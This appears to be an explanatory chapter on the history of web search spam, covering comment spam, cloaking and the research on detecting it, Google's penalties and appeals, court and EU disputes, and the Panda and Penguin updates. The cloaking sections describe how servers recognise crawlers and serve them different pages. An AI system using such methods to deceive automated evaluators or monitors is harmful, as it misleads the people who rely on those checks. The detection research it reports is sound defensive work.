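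In *rel=“nofollow”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2005) welcomed nofollow as a way of fighting the economics of comment spam. But he also reported a prediction by another programmer, Mark Pilgrim, that spammers would keep posting in the hope of hitting an undefended site, and Pilgrim was right. Suppose a program can post to a million blogs for a few dollars, and 90% of them use nofollow. The spammer still gets 100,000 links that count, and checking which blogs don't use nofollow might cost more than posting to all of them.

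In 2019, Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* concluded that the nofollow label had not prevented comment spam. Google had just closed the comments on its own blog for site owners after finding most of them off-topic or spammy. But Google could control rankings, and a spam comment with the label no longer moved the spammer's page up the results, even if it still annoyed the blogger.

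Nofollow also discarded honest recommendations, since the software labelled every link in the comments, whoever had posted it. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel worried that this would damage the dense linking between blogs, and noted that Yahoo's search blog had announced the label but not adopted it. They proposed comparing the vocabulary of the blog post, the comment and the page it linked to. A comment on a personal blog would stand out if it linked to a casino, while a relevant comment could keep its link. A spammer could get around this too by copying some words from the post, but would then have to write a different comment for each blog.

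The label also could do little about site owners who sold links and left it off. Google later fought that trade with penalties and, from 2012, with its Penguin update. An evaluator that relies on third-party statements is harder to fool than one that relies on the evaluated party's own words, but only while those statements are hard to fake. Comments let spammers create links from other sites with almost no effort, and companies now exploit the same weakness by planting recommendations on forums for AI search engines to find.

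## Cloaking and its detection, 2004 to 2016

Search engines could look for repeated words and suspicious links only in the pages their crawlers received, and they assumed that visitors received the same pages. A site owner can break this assumption by cloaking, which means programming the web server to send a keyword-stuffed page to crawlers and a sales page to everyone else. This is possible because the server answers each request separately.

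*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) describes a case from May 2011, when searches for the celebrity Bethenny Frankel were popular. The preview of the eighth Google result for "bethenney frankel twitter" showed text and pictures about her. When the researchers clicked on the result from a Windows computer, they reached an advertisement for fake antivirus software. They then requested the same address while posing as Google's crawler. The server apparently detected that the request came from outside Google's network, and it sent them to the site's harmless home page instead of the scam or the page it served to Google's crawler.

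### How a server recognises a crawler

A request to a web server normally includes the name of the program that sent it, in a field called the user agent. Requests from Google's crawler contain the name "Googlebot". Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina explain that search companies identify their crawlers partly so that site owners can block them from some pages or limit their traffic. A server can easily check for the name, but anyone can write "Googlebot" in the field.

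The sender's network address is harder to fake, because the server sends its reply there. Cloakers therefore keep lists of the addresses search companies use. If an address isn't on the list, the server can look up the domain name registered for it, which may show that it belongs to Google.

Browsers also tend to report which page a visitor came from, so a cloaker can show the scam only to people who click on a search result. On a hacked site, this helps hide the scam from the owner, who usually goes there directly and sees the normal page.

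A visitor's behaviour can also suggest that it is a crawler. Simple crawlers do not click on anything or run the JavaScript programs embedded in many web pages. They also return to the same pages regularly, so some servers show the scam only on a first visit.

### Why one copy is not enough

To detect cloaking, a search engine has to compare the page its crawler receives with the page visitors see, because neither copy reveals the deception on its own. Wu and Davison point out in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006) that a spammer can send the crawler high-quality text copied from CNN or Wikipedia. The version for customers may look like an ordinary shop.

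Comparing one crawler copy of a page with one browser copy isn't enough to detect cloaking, because many pages change between visits. Wu and Davison give the example of a college home page that features a different professor each time it loads. Two browsers would receive different text from that page, just as a crawler and a browser would.

In a preliminary study for the 2005 workshop proceedings that Davison edited, he and Wu therefore downloaded each page four times, twice while posing as Googlebot and twice as an ordinary browser. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the sets of words in the crawler's copies, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ those in the browser's, their measure of cloaking was

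$$D = |(C_1 \cap C_2) \setminus (B_1 \cup B_2)| + |(B_1 \cap B_2) \setminus (C_1 \cup C_2)|$$

The first part counts words that the crawler received both times and the browser never did, and the second part counts the reverse. A professor's name that appears in only one of the four copies adds nothing to $D$.

Wu and Davison flagged a page if $D$ was greater than 8. They applied this test to 47,170 pages that Google ranked in the top 200 for 257 popular queries, and flagged 4,083, about 9%. They inspected 100 of the flagged pages by hand. They judged 33 to be manipulating the rankings and 35 to be acceptable, and could not decide about the other 32.

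### Benign differences

Some of the acceptable differences help search engines. Many sites add a code to their links to track each visitor but leave it out for crawlers, which would otherwise see a page as changed on every visit. Other sites leave advertisements out of the crawler's copy, which keeps paid links from counting as recommendations in a ranking based on links.

Alan Perkins considered any version of a page made specially for crawlers to be spam, whatever it contained. Wu and Davison thought it unfair to penalise harmless cases. They called any systematic difference between the copies sent to crawlers and to browsers "syntactic cloaking", and used "semantic cloaking" for differences in meaning that were likely to deceive a ranking algorithm.

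Sites also adapt pages to the visitor's screen or location. *How Google defines IP delivery, geolocation, and cloaking* (Ohye, 2008) explained that a baseball site could feature the Yankees for visitors from New York, as long as it treated Googlebot like any other visitor from the same place and not as if it came from a country of its own. An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to guess the site owner's intentions. But Ohye also warned site owners that they were at high risk if the file served to the crawler was not identical to the one served to a typical user, and even a page that only displays the current time would fail that test.

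Paywalls are a harder case because a newspaper wants Google to index its full articles but wants readers to pay for them. Google's 2008 rules allowed this if people who arrived from a search could read the first article free. Under its current policy, Google does not count a paywall as cloaking if the crawler can see everything a subscriber sees and the site follows Google's "Flexible Sampling" guidance on free samples. A searcher can now click on a result and find a request for payment where the crawler found an article. The rule against cloaking would forbid this difference if Google had not made an exception for it.

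Some publishers send everyone the full article and use JavaScript to hide it from people who haven't paid. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search On JavaScript-Based Paywalls* (2025) reports that Google advises against this because it does not reliably limit access.

### Detecting differences in meaning

Fetching four copies of every page would take a lot of resources for an engine with billions of pages, so in their 2006 study Wu and Davison started with two. They had noticed that spammers usually gave the crawler many more words than the browser. They therefore kept a page for further inspection only if the crawler's copy contained several words that the browser's copy lacked. They set the threshold at three.

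They tried this on 4.38 million pages from the Open Directory, and 364,993 of them, or 8.3%, remained after the first step. The researchers then downloaded two more copies of each remaining page, for a total of about 9.5 million downloads. Downloading four copies of every page would have taken 17.5 million.

In the second step, a classifier examined 162 features of the four copies, such as the number of links and how much the copies differed. The classifier was a support vector machine, which learns from labelled examples how to separate two classes. Wu and Davison had labelled 1,285 pages from their earlier collection by hand, 539 of them as deceptive. They trained the classifier on 60% of these pages and tested it on the rest, using five random splits. On average, 93% of the pages it flagged were deceptive, and it found 85% of the deceptive pages.

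These figures are probably too favourable, because the labelled collection included many pages from the same deceptive sites. A random split would often put one page from a site in the training set and a similar one in the test set. The directory provided a fairer test. Wu and Davison checked 400 of the 364,993 remaining pages by hand and found 52 deceptive ones. The classifier caught 43 of those and wrongly flagged 4 others.

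From these results they estimated that about 52,000 pages in the directory, or more than 1%, used deceptive cloaking. The directory's volunteer editors presumably looked at the pages in ordinary browsers, where they would not have seen text meant for crawlers.

The additional copies were worth the extra work. With only the first two copies, the classifier found 90% of the deceptive pages in the sample, but nearly a quarter of the pages it flagged were not deceptive. Wu and Davison expected search engine operators to prefer missing some cloaked pages over wrongly flagging legitimate sites.

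They sent all their requests from a university network. A server that identified crawlers only by IP address, not by declared name, would have treated their imitation crawler as an ordinary visitor and sent it the same page as the browser, so their estimate is a minimum.

### How long cloaked results survived

Wang and colleagues measured how long cloaked pages stayed in search results by repeating the same searches. From 1 March to 1 August 2011, their system, Dagger, collected the top 100 results for each search from Google, Yahoo and Bing. It searched for a constantly changing set of popular terms from sources such as Google and Twitter every four hours, and for a fixed set of 230 terms related to medicines once a day. It examined over 47 million results.

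Dagger visited each page both posing as a user who had clicked on the search result and posing as Googlebot. It discarded the almost 90% of pages whose two copies were nearly the same. It then compared the user's copy with the snippet, the short excerpt below a search result. The snippet comes from the copy that the real crawler received, so it gave the researchers some evidence of what the server had sent to Google. Finally, Dagger compared the structure of the two copies, since a news site or blog changes its text far more often than its layout.

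The researchers checked 317 of the Google results that Dagger had flagged and found that 29 (9.1%) came from sites that sent different content to crawlers and users for legitimate reasons.

For the medicine terms, an average of 9.4% of Google's results were cloaked, compared with 7.7% of Yahoo's and 4.0% of Bing's. The rates for popular terms up to early May were much lower, at 1.11% for Google, 0.84% for Yahoo and 0.25% for Bing. The choice of search term mattered more than the choice of engine. On Google, 61% of the results for "viagra 50mg canada" were cloaked, compared with 7% for the median medicine term.

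Cloaked results for popular terms were also mostly far down the list. On Google they were 4.7 times as common in positions 91 to 100 as in the top ten. A celebrity may be in the news for only a few days, which leaves spammers little time to raise a page's ranking. Demand for medicines such as Viagra is more constant, and cloaked pages for them were spread evenly over the top 100.

Nearly 40% of the cloaked Google results for popular terms disappeared from the top 100 within a day, compared with a baseline of 20% for all results. After a week, about 35% of the cloaked results remained, compared with about 65% of all results. Many ordinary results disappeared because the rankings for news topics change quickly.

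The gap suggests that Google was removing or demoting cloaked pages, but it does not prove that Google had detected the cloaking, because the pages may have relied on other spam techniques that stopped working. Google was slower with the medicine terms. After two days, 30% of the cloaked results for those terms had gone, compared with 45% for popular terms.

Most cloaked results stayed in the top 100 for at least 12 hours. The pages themselves lasted longer, with more than 80% still cloaking a week later. Wang and colleagues concluded that cloaking would continue as long as 12 hours of visitors were worth more than the cost of getting a page into the results.

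Like Wu and Davison, they could not send requests from Google's own crawler addresses, but they argued that this hardly mattered. If a server recognises a fake Googlebot and sends it a harmless page, that page still differs from the scam that users receive, and Dagger detects the difference. To check this, the researchers revisited 20,000 cloaked pages through Google Translate, which fetches pages from a Google address. More than half used address-based cloaking, and Dagger had detected all of them.

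This test was weaker than it sounds, since the sample apparently consisted of pages that Dagger had already flagged. If a server sent the impostor the same scam as everyone else, Dagger would receive two identical copies and discard the page, so it would never enter the sample. Wang and colleagues thought cloakers would avoid this because it could expose the scam to security crawlers. That is plausible, but their test could not confirm it.

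### Ten cloaking packages

Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues had access to Google's network for their 2016 paper, *Cloak of Visibility*, because most of them worked at the company. To learn what cloakers used, they first searched underground forums for discussions of cloaking software and obtained the ten most popular packages, which cost between $167 and $13,188.

The researchers compared the six most sophisticated packages in detail. All six checked the visitor's address, user agent and referring page. Four could look up the domain name behind an address, and three tested whether the visitor ran JavaScript. Two required the visitor to click on something within a few minutes of arriving, which would stop a crawler that saved links to visit later. Two showed the real page to each address only once in 24 hours.

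Cloakers could get ready-made address lists. Three of the ten packages used the same subscription service, which cost $350 a year and updated its list of 54,166 crawler addresses twice a day. Another package had a list of more than 50 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies and whole universities such as MIT. Nearly all the packages could also generate the page shown to the crawler. The most advanced one searched for the chosen keywords, copied text from the top results and mixed in more of the same keywords.

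To detect cloaking, Invernizzi and colleagues visited every page with 11 browsing profiles. Three posed as Googlebot from Google's network, six used addresses in a commercial data centre, one imitated a person at home, and one imitated a person on a mobile phone. Some ran a full version of Chrome, arrived through a search page and clicked the largest link they found.

Each profile fetched the page three times, so that the researchers could measure how much the page changed without any cloaking. They compared the text, page structure, images, screenshots and network requests, then divided the differences between profiles by the differences within each profile. A 25% difference between a crawler and a user would be suspicious on a page that otherwise never changes, but it would be weak evidence of cloaking on a news page if 20% of the page changes whenever the same browser reloads it.

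The researchers trained and tested a classifier on 94,946 web addresses. About 75,000 came from a list of popular websites, which they assumed did not cloak, and the rest were shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. The classifier labeled 95.5% of the addresses correctly. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the popular sites and missed 18% of the counterfeit shops. Some of these apparent errors were mistakes in the original labels, since a few popular sites carried cloaked advertisements and many of the shops did not cloak.

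A false positive rate of 0.9% is low, but it could still be a problem where cloaking is rare. If 100 of 10,000 pages cloak, the classifier would catch 82 of them at these error rates, but it would also flag 89 pages that don't cloak.

Invernizzi and colleagues then examined 135,577 search results and advertisements from Google and found cloaking in 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the advertisements. The search results came from queries about luxury brands such as Gucci, and the advertisements were for weight-loss products and popular mobile apps. The researchers chose these topics because they attract scammers, so the rates don't apply to the whole web. The researchers also did not track whether Google later removed the pages, so the figures don't show how much cloaking Google failed to catch.

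Almost half of the cloaked advertisements checked for JavaScript, compared with 22.4% of the cloaked search results. About 61% of the advertisements changed the page's content instead of redirecting the visitor, so a detector that looked only for suspicious redirects, as several earlier ones had, would have missed them.

### Evidence from real browsers

Comparing views works because cloakers must show crawlers content that ranks well or passes inspection, and show customers different content containing the offer that makes money. A detector can find this difference without knowing which signals the server checks, provided that the server accepts one of the detector's profiles as a crawler and another as a customer.

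Invernizzi and colleagues visited each address 33 times, so checking about 230,000 addresses took more than 7 million visits. They found that a smaller set of profiles, with Googlebot and the desktop and mobile versions of Chrome, kept false positives fairly low but missed about twice as many cloaked pages as the full set.

Invernizzi and colleagues also expected search engines' imitation customers to become less convincing. Other researchers had shown that a server can distinguish browsers by details such as screen size, installed fonts and the order of the fields in a request. The ten packages ignored most of these details, probably because simpler checks still worked. If search engines improved their imitations, the sellers would have a reason to check these details too. Stricter checks would turn away some of the cloakers' real customers, but the researchers still thought cloaking would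 become harder for search engines to detect.

They therefore proposed using real people's browsers, which do not have to imitate anything. In one version, the search engine would attach a short digest of the crawler's copy to each link in its results. The user's browser would compare the digest with the page it received and display a warning if the two differed too much. News sites would cause false alarms, because their pages often change after the crawler's visit.

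In the other version, volunteers' browsers would anonymously send digests to the search engine. If a digest did not match the crawler's copy, the engine would fetch the page again to check whether it had changed, and could remove the page if the mismatch remained. The digests would have to leave out private content from logged-in pages. Someone could also send false digests to get a competitor removed. The engine could rely on the majority of reports, but a page with few visitors might not have enough of them.

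The idea dates to at least 2005, when Marc Najork, one of the Microsoft researchers who had studied stitched pages, received a patent for a browser toolbar that would report what users saw. In 2011, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that anyone was using such a method. Google has since added a related check to Chrome, though not for ranking pages. A language model on the user's device helps identify scams. Google says one advantage is that the check examines pages as they appear to users, since some sites change their appearance to evade security crawlers.

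Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggested in 2005 that a search engine's crawler could avoid cloaking by identifying itself as an ordinary browser. If it always did so, site owners would lose the control they have when crawlers declare their names, but an engine could use a declared crawler for most visits and a disguised one to check a sample of pages.

Those visits would have to come from addresses that cloakers did not know, and each visit could expose its address. If a page vanished from the results soon after a visit from an unfamiliar address, its owner could guess that the visitor was the search engine. The engine could make the connection less obvious by waiting to remove the page, but the scam would then stay in the results longer.

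AI agents that fetch web pages face the same difficulty, because servers can recognise them too. An AI judge that receives a PDF has an easier task, since everyone gets the same file and the judge can compare the file's text with its printed appearance.

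## Published rules, penalties and appeals, 2002 to 2026

Since 2002 Google has published guidelines for site owners on what it regards as spam, and it has since added notices of penalties and a way to contest them. If a search engine dropped a site without explanation after detecting a cloaked page or a link farm, an owner who had broken a rule by accident would not know what to fix.

### From guidelines to spam policies

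The early guidelines fitted on one web page. They told site owners to make pages for users, not for search engines, and warned against hidden text, cloaking, irrelevant keywords and links arranged to raise a site's PageRank. For techniques not listed, the rule of thumb was that site owners should feel comfortable explaining to a competitor what they had done.

According to Rank Math's *What Are Google Search Essentials?*, Google now calls its guidelines Search Essentials and divides them into technical requirements, spam policies and best practices. By late 2026 the spam policies had 16 headings. Some, such as keyword stuffing and hidden text, cover techniques from the 1990s.

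Google (2024) announced three new policies in March of that year. One forbids buying an expired domain mainly to exploit its old ranking, for instance by putting casino pages on a former elementary school's site. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had described this technique 19 years earlier. Another forbids "scaled content abuse", generating many pages primarily to manipulate rankings. The policy applies however the pages are made, so it covers both the German operator's stitched sentences and text from a language model, and Google does not have to determine which of the two a page contains.

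The third policy, on site reputation, forbids publishing third-party content on a site mainly to exploit the ranking the site has earned with its own work. The search industry calls this practice "parasite SEO". It works because Google generally presumes that a page is about as good as the other pages on its domain, so an article about payday loans can rank better on a respected newspaper's site than on the lender's own.

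All three policies depend on why somebody published a page, which a program can't observe directly. Google also reserves the right to act against spam techniques it has not listed. In September 2024 it clarified that trying to circumvent the policies can itself lower a site's ranking (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies*, 2024). In May 2026 it extended its definition of spam to include manipulating AI-generated answers.

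### How a manual action works

A manual action is a penalty that Google imposes after a person reviews a site. Google's detection software or a report from the public can prompt the review. Google does not promise to act on each report, but it says it uses reports to improve its automatic detection.

A reviewer then examines the site and, in a site reputation case, considers whether the suspect pages match the rest of the site in design and quality, whether anyone takes responsibility for them, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor decides the case. Google gives the example of a business publication with an unsigned article about CBD oils, copied from an online marketplace and unreachable from the publication's own menus. Google would probably act against that article, but probably not against a news site's cooking section by a named freelancer, even with paid links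 to cookware shops, if the news site clearly edits the section and takes responsibility for it.

If the reviewer finds a violation, Google lowers the ranking of some or all of the site's pages, or removes them from its results. Google notifies the owner through Search Console, its free service for people who run websites. It does not notify owners when its ranking software demotes their pages.

The owner then has to repair the site. In a site reputation case, this can mean deleting the pages or adding a "noindex" instruction, which tells search engines to leave them out of results. Some owners also blocked the crawler from the pages, which prevented it from reading the instruction. Google changed its documentation to warn against this, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Policy Manual Actions Next Steps* (2025).

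An owner can also move the pages. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) says that moving them to a new domain with no reputation is unlikely to cause trouble, but moving them to another established site may transfer the violation. Even after the owner fixes the violation, the penalty stays until the owner files a reconsideration request and Google accepts it. If the owner continues the violation on new subdomains or sites, Google may remove more of the site from its results.

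### BMW and J.C. Penney

In early February 2006 Google removed BMW's German site, bmw.de, from its index. The site contained doorway pages, which are built to rank for particular searches and send visitors to another page. BMW's were full of text about used cars and similar subjects, which Google's crawler indexed, but a visitor's browser ran a script that immediately loaded a different page with far less text.

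Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, announced on his blog that Google had removed BMW's site as part of a push against spam in languages other than English. BMW admitted using doorway pages but denied trying to mislead anyone. It took the pages down, and Google restored the site within days.

Google treated the American department store J.C. Penney more severely five years later. For months, including the 2010 Christmas season, Penney ranked at or near the top for searches as varied as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". David Segal of the *New York Times* asked Doug Pierce, a search specialist at Blue Fountain Media, to find out why. Pierce found 2,015 pages that linked phrases such as "evening dresses" and "little black dress" to Penney's site. Many of the pages were on sites unrelated to clothes.

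Segal took the evidence to Google, which began a manual action on the evening of 9 February 2011. At 7 p.m. Penney ranked first for "Samsonite carry on luggage", and two hours later it ranked 71st. Across 59 search terms, its average position fell from 1.3 on 1 February to 52 on 10 February. Penney said it had not authorised the links, and it dismissed its search consultants. Search Engine Land reported in May 2011 that Penney's rankings had returned after about 90 days.

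Cutts told Segal that Google had already caught Penney breaking the rules three times, most recently in November 2010. Each time Google had reduced the site's rankings, but nobody had checked afterward whether the violations continued. Penney received a three-month penalty only after a newspaper investigation.

### Penalties against counterfeit shops

Both companies had well-known sites that they could not abandon, but sellers of counterfeit goods can discard a site and open another. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) measured how well penalties worked against these sellers. From November 2013 to July 2014, the researchers ran 100 Google searches a day for each of 16 luxury brands or product types and examined the top 100 results.

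The researchers found 2.77 million poisoned search results, which looked relevant but led to shops selling counterfeits. The links went through 27,008 doorway sites, most of them hacked, to 7,484 shops. A classifier trained on the pages' code attributed 58% of the poisoned results to 52 campaigns. For each of the five worst-affected brands, between 31% and 42% of the top 100 results were poisoned at some point in the study.

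To estimate sales, the researchers started 1,408 test orders at 290 shops and stopped before paying. The shops numbered their orders in sequence. If one test order is number 500 and another a week later is number 570, other people placed at most 69 orders in between. Actual sales may be lower, because the shops assigned a number before the customer paid.

For the four campaigns the researchers examined in detail, orders tended to rise and fall with the number of poisoned results, which suggests that demoting those results can reduce orders. The largest campaign lost most of its results in December 2013. Its orders declined soon afterwards, and its shops then stopped processing payments. The researchers could not tell whether Google had demoted the campaign or its operators had given up. Another campaign had almost no results in the top ten during most of March 2014 but hundreds in the top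 100, and its orders held steady. Pushing a counterfeit shop off the first page may therefore not be enough to reduce its orders.

Google also put the warning "This site may be hacked" under some results, though users could still click on them. Only 2.5% of the poisoned results had the label. One reason is that Google usually labelled a hacked site's home page but not the deeper pages, where the redirects tended to be. Labelling every poisoned result from those sites would have increased the labelled share by half, to less than 4%. Where the researchers could observe the timing, a doorway had been in use for an average of 13 to 32 days before Google labelled it.

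The brands went to court to seize the shops' domain names. Two organisations acting for them took almost 40,000 domains in about two years, but the researchers saw only 290 of the 7,484 shops in their sample (3.9%) lose theirs. Those shops had been in the search results for about seven to ten weeks on average. The operators then redirected the doorways of 187 of the 290 shops to new shops. One campaign replaced a seized shop selling fake Abercrombie clothes within 24 hours. A new domain cost a few dollars, and seizing one through the courts cost 50 to 100 times as much.

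### A botnet under little pressure

*Juice* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2013) is a study of a single network of hacked websites, which the researchers called GR. Its operator used it to promote scams in searches for popular topics. After about 40 attempts, the researchers persuaded the owner of a hacked site to send them the malicious code, which they used to monitor the network for nine months from October 2011.

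GR averaged only 695 active sites and used only 1,497 different sites over the nine months. Networks that send spam email, by contrast, can lose and replace thousands of computers in a day. More than half of the GR sites that were cleaned had stayed in the network for over two months.

The operator also seemed unworried. His code could generate emergency domain names in case someone shut down a central server, but he had not registered any of them for the coming year. After one update, a third of the sites kept running old versions of the code, which promoted outdated search terms. He also kept sending links to sites that had already left the network, which did not help him. A spammer who struggled to rank would probably have fixed these problems.

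The researchers' earlier cloaking study included data on the same network from 2011. During its best ten days that April, GR accounted for 58% of the cloaked results they found for popular searches. It could fill the results for a new search term within 24 hours. Google took more than 48 hours to begin responding, and by then the most profitable day or two had passed. This was still much faster than its response to the counterfeit shops' doorways, probably because many of these results led to fake antivirus software, which Google's malware warnings covered.

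Cutting off the money seems to have worked better than cleaning up hacked sites. In June 2011 the FBI acted against the fake antivirus business, and from July to October hardly any of GR's search results redirected users to a scam. The operator later tried selling software and clicks, but never at the same level. The evidence covers only one network and one police operation, so the timing could be a coincidence, but Wang and colleagues found no comparable drop from the cleanups.

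### When cheating pays

These cases fit a simple calculation. Cheating pays if

$$gT > L, \qquad L = c + hD$$

Here $g$ is the extra profit per day from cheating, $T$ is the number of days before the evaluator responds, and $L$ is the expected loss when caught. $L$ is the cost $c$ of replacing whatever the cheater loses, plus the honest profit of $h$ per day that the penalty takes away for $D$ days.

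Suppose a counterfeiter spends $50 to register and promote a domain. The shop has no honest business to lose, so $h$ is zero and $L$ is $50. If the shop survives for 58 days, near the middle of the range for seized shops in *Search + Seizure*, it needs to earn 86 cents a day to break even.

The profit from one fake handbag could cover the $50 cost. Wang and colleagues report that a typical one sold for $250 and cost as little as $20 to make. At a counterfeit Chanel shop whose visitor statistics they could read, about one visit in 151 led to an order. At that rate, ignoring shipping and payment fees, the counterfeiter would recover the $50 after about 33 visits on average. If Google found the shop in two days instead of 58, the counterfeiter would need only 16 or 17 visits a day to break even. Detection therefore has to be very fast, or cover nearly all of a campaign's domains at once, to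 make the business unprofitable.

An established company has much more to lose. Suppose a retailer makes $20,000 a day from honest search traffic, and purchased links add $5,000 a day. If Google removes the site for 90 days, the length of Penney's penalty, the retailer loses $1.8 million, and the links pay off only if they go undetected for more than 360 days. If the removal lasts three days, closer to BMW's, the retailer loses $60,000 and the links pay for themselves after 12 days.

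The comparison leaves out damage to the company's reputation, and it assumes that Google always catches the retailer eventually. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the expected loss is a quarter as large and the 360 days become 90. Penney's three earlier violations suggest that a serious penalty was far from certain.

The calculation also treats the company as one decision-maker. Penney blamed its links on people acting without its approval. A consultant who earns a fee or a bonus for higher rankings gets part of $gT$, but the client bears most of $L$, so the consultant may take risks that the client would refuse.

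A long penalty can also hurt the search engine, because the companies it would deter are often the ones users would miss. People who search for "BMW" expect to find BMW, so Google gives them bad results if it hides the company for three months. Google can permanently ban an unknown counterfeit shop without anyone missing it, but the shop's owner hardly cares.

### Harm to people who did not cheat

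Penalties can also fall on victims. If Google demoted a hacked site in the GR network, the owner lost visitors because of something a stranger had done and hidden by cloaking. A warning label at least alerts the owner, which Wang and colleagues describe as one of its purposes. But alerting owners may not be enough. *Juice* reports contacting nearly 70 owners of GR sites, of whom only seven removed the code.

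Links cause a different problem, because the owner of a site doesn't control who links to it. If Google penalises sites for purchased links, a company can buy conspicuously bad links to a competitor's site to get it penalised. The search industry calls this negative SEO. Google once told site owners on its help pages that competitors could do almost nothing to harm their ranking. In 2012, the year it began to demote sites more aggressively for bad links, Google changed this to a statement that it worked hard to prevent such harm.

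In October 2012 Google also introduced a disavow tool, which lets site owners upload a list of pages or whole domains and ask Google to ignore their links. Google treats the list as a strong suggestion and warns that careless use can hurt a site, since an owner may disavow helpful links. The tool gave victims of negative SEO a defence, and owners under a manual action used it for links they could not persuade other sites to remove. It also meant that innocent owners had to search their incoming links for ones they had never asked for.

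Google could avoid the problem by ignoring bad links without penalising anyone, as it does with the keywords meta tag. Buying links to a competitor's site would then be a waste of money. But a company that bought links for itself would lose only what it paid for them, so $L$ would be close to zero. Penalties deter more strongly, but competitors can exploit them whenever the evaluator cannot tell who was responsible for the manipulation.

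### Court cases in the United States

Site owners have also challenged Google's right to penalise them. In 2002 Google lowered the PageRank scores of Search King, an Oklahoma company whose advertising network arranged paid links on highly ranked sites. Search King sued, claiming that Google had deliberately damaged its business relationships. In 2003 a federal court dismissed the case. It held that PageRank scores were opinions about the importance of websites, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered them even if Google had lowered them on purpose.

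A company called e-ventures sued after Google removed its sites from the index. A federal court sided with Google in 2017, as Search Engine Roundtable's *US Court Sides With Google Over Penalizing Web Sites For Spam* (2017) reported. The court reasoned that removing the sites was protected speech because it was not a false statement.

Both decisions give a search engine wide freedom to punish spam, and the same reasoning would also protect many mistaken penalties. The courts were deciding whether Google could lawfully express its judgment of a site, not whether that judgment was fair.

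### The European dispute over site reputation

European regulators approached the question through competition law. Google started issuing manual actions under the site reputation policy in the United States in May 2024, and many European sites received them in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025). Publishers objected that sponsored sections and product reviews with paid links were an ordinary source of income. Stanciuc notes in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026) that a manual action could remove such a section from search almost overnight.

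The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy on 13 November 2025, according to Berry's *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim* (2025). It acted under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest technology platforms and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission wanted to know whether Google treated publishers on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. It said the policy seemed to affect "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025).

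Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* called the investigation misguided. Google argued that a lender that pays a respected site to publish its advertising deceives users and the ranking software, and lowers the ranking of smaller sites that compete on their own content. It added that a German court had found the policy valid and reasonable.

The two sides were partly describing different pages. An unsigned loan advertisement hidden on a medical site is hard to defend, but few would call a newspaper's well-edited coupon section spam, though an outside company may have supplied the content of both. They disagreed about how Google should treat the many pages between these extremes, and how much income a publisher should lose if a reviewer misjudged a page.

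Google offered changes in May 2026 and announced a settlement of its approach on 28 August. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions under this policy stopped affecting results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) on 30 August. A publisher can still receive a manual action, but it can lower or remove pages only in results for users elsewhere.

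Within the area, Google may instead treat the disputed section as separate from the rest of the site. It then stops presuming that the section is as good as the site's other pages and, over time, ranks it on its own merits, so that casino pages compete with other casino pages. This is close to discounting, since the section suffers no further penalty. In the calculation, Google reduces $g$ and leaves $L$ near zero. A publisher who tries parasite SEO in Europe risks little more than having the content rank where it would have ranked anyway, and may profit in the meantime.

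Owners in the area also gained stronger rights of appeal. Google committed to answering their reconsideration requests quickly and with more detailed reasons, and eligible sites can then take a dispute to mediation. In *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed what he called the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers". Google still maintains that applying the law too broadly could stop it from protecting its search results. The Commission said it would monitor the new arrangement.

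## Changes to Google's ranking against spam, 2003 to 2026

Google's reviewers can examine only a limited number of sites, so the company deals with most spam by changing its ranking software. One change can lower the rankings of millions of pages at once, including legitimate ones. Site owners can request reconsideration after a manual action, but not after a change to the software.

In November 2003, just before the Christmas season, many online shops suddenly lost their Google rankings. Search marketers named the change Florida, and Google did not explain it. Many of the pages that fell had repeated one commercial phrase in their titles, text and incoming links, so some marketers concluded that Google had begun to filter pages that overused a single phrase. If they were right, repetition had still been raising rankings five years after Google's prototype limited its effect. Others thought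 Google had changed how it interpreted queries. Shop owners who did not consider themselves spammers could not tell which theory was right or what to fix.

### Panda and thin content

*The enshittification of online search?* (2025) calls Panda, released in February 2011, Google's first major publicly announced update. The update followed months of trouble with content farms, companies that look up what people search for and produce cheap articles to match. *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) gives eHow as an example, though Google did not name any sites.

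A content farm could rank well without hidden text, cloaking or a link farm. Its articles contained little information, but they matched the query and read like ordinary English, so a detector looking for those techniques would find nothing.

Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) said that Panda would lower the rankings of sites that add little value for users or copy from other sites, and that it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. Two months later, Google extended Panda to English-language users worldwide. Google (2011) also began, in some "high-confidence situations", to use data on which sites people had blocked from their results. This signal came from searchers, so a site owner could not change it by rewriting a page.

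Panda scores whole sites. In a 2016 interview, which Schwartz reported in *Google Panda demotes or adjusts your rankings down*, Gary Illyes of Google said that Panda looks at the vast majority of a site's pages and adjusts the ranking of each page accordingly. This makes sense against content farms, because one thin article is hard to tell from a short useful one, but ten thousand of them form a pattern. The drawback is that a good article on a poor site also ranks lower.

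### Penguin and link schemes

Penguin followed in April 2012, about a year after the J.C. Penney affair. Google (2012) aimed it at sites that broke its existing guidelines through keyword stuffing or link schemes. One example in the announcement was a page of "spun" text (copied material that software rewords to look new) containing links unrelated to the text around them. Google expected regular users to notice a difference in about 3.1% of English queries and 5% of Polish ones, since spam was heavier in some languages.

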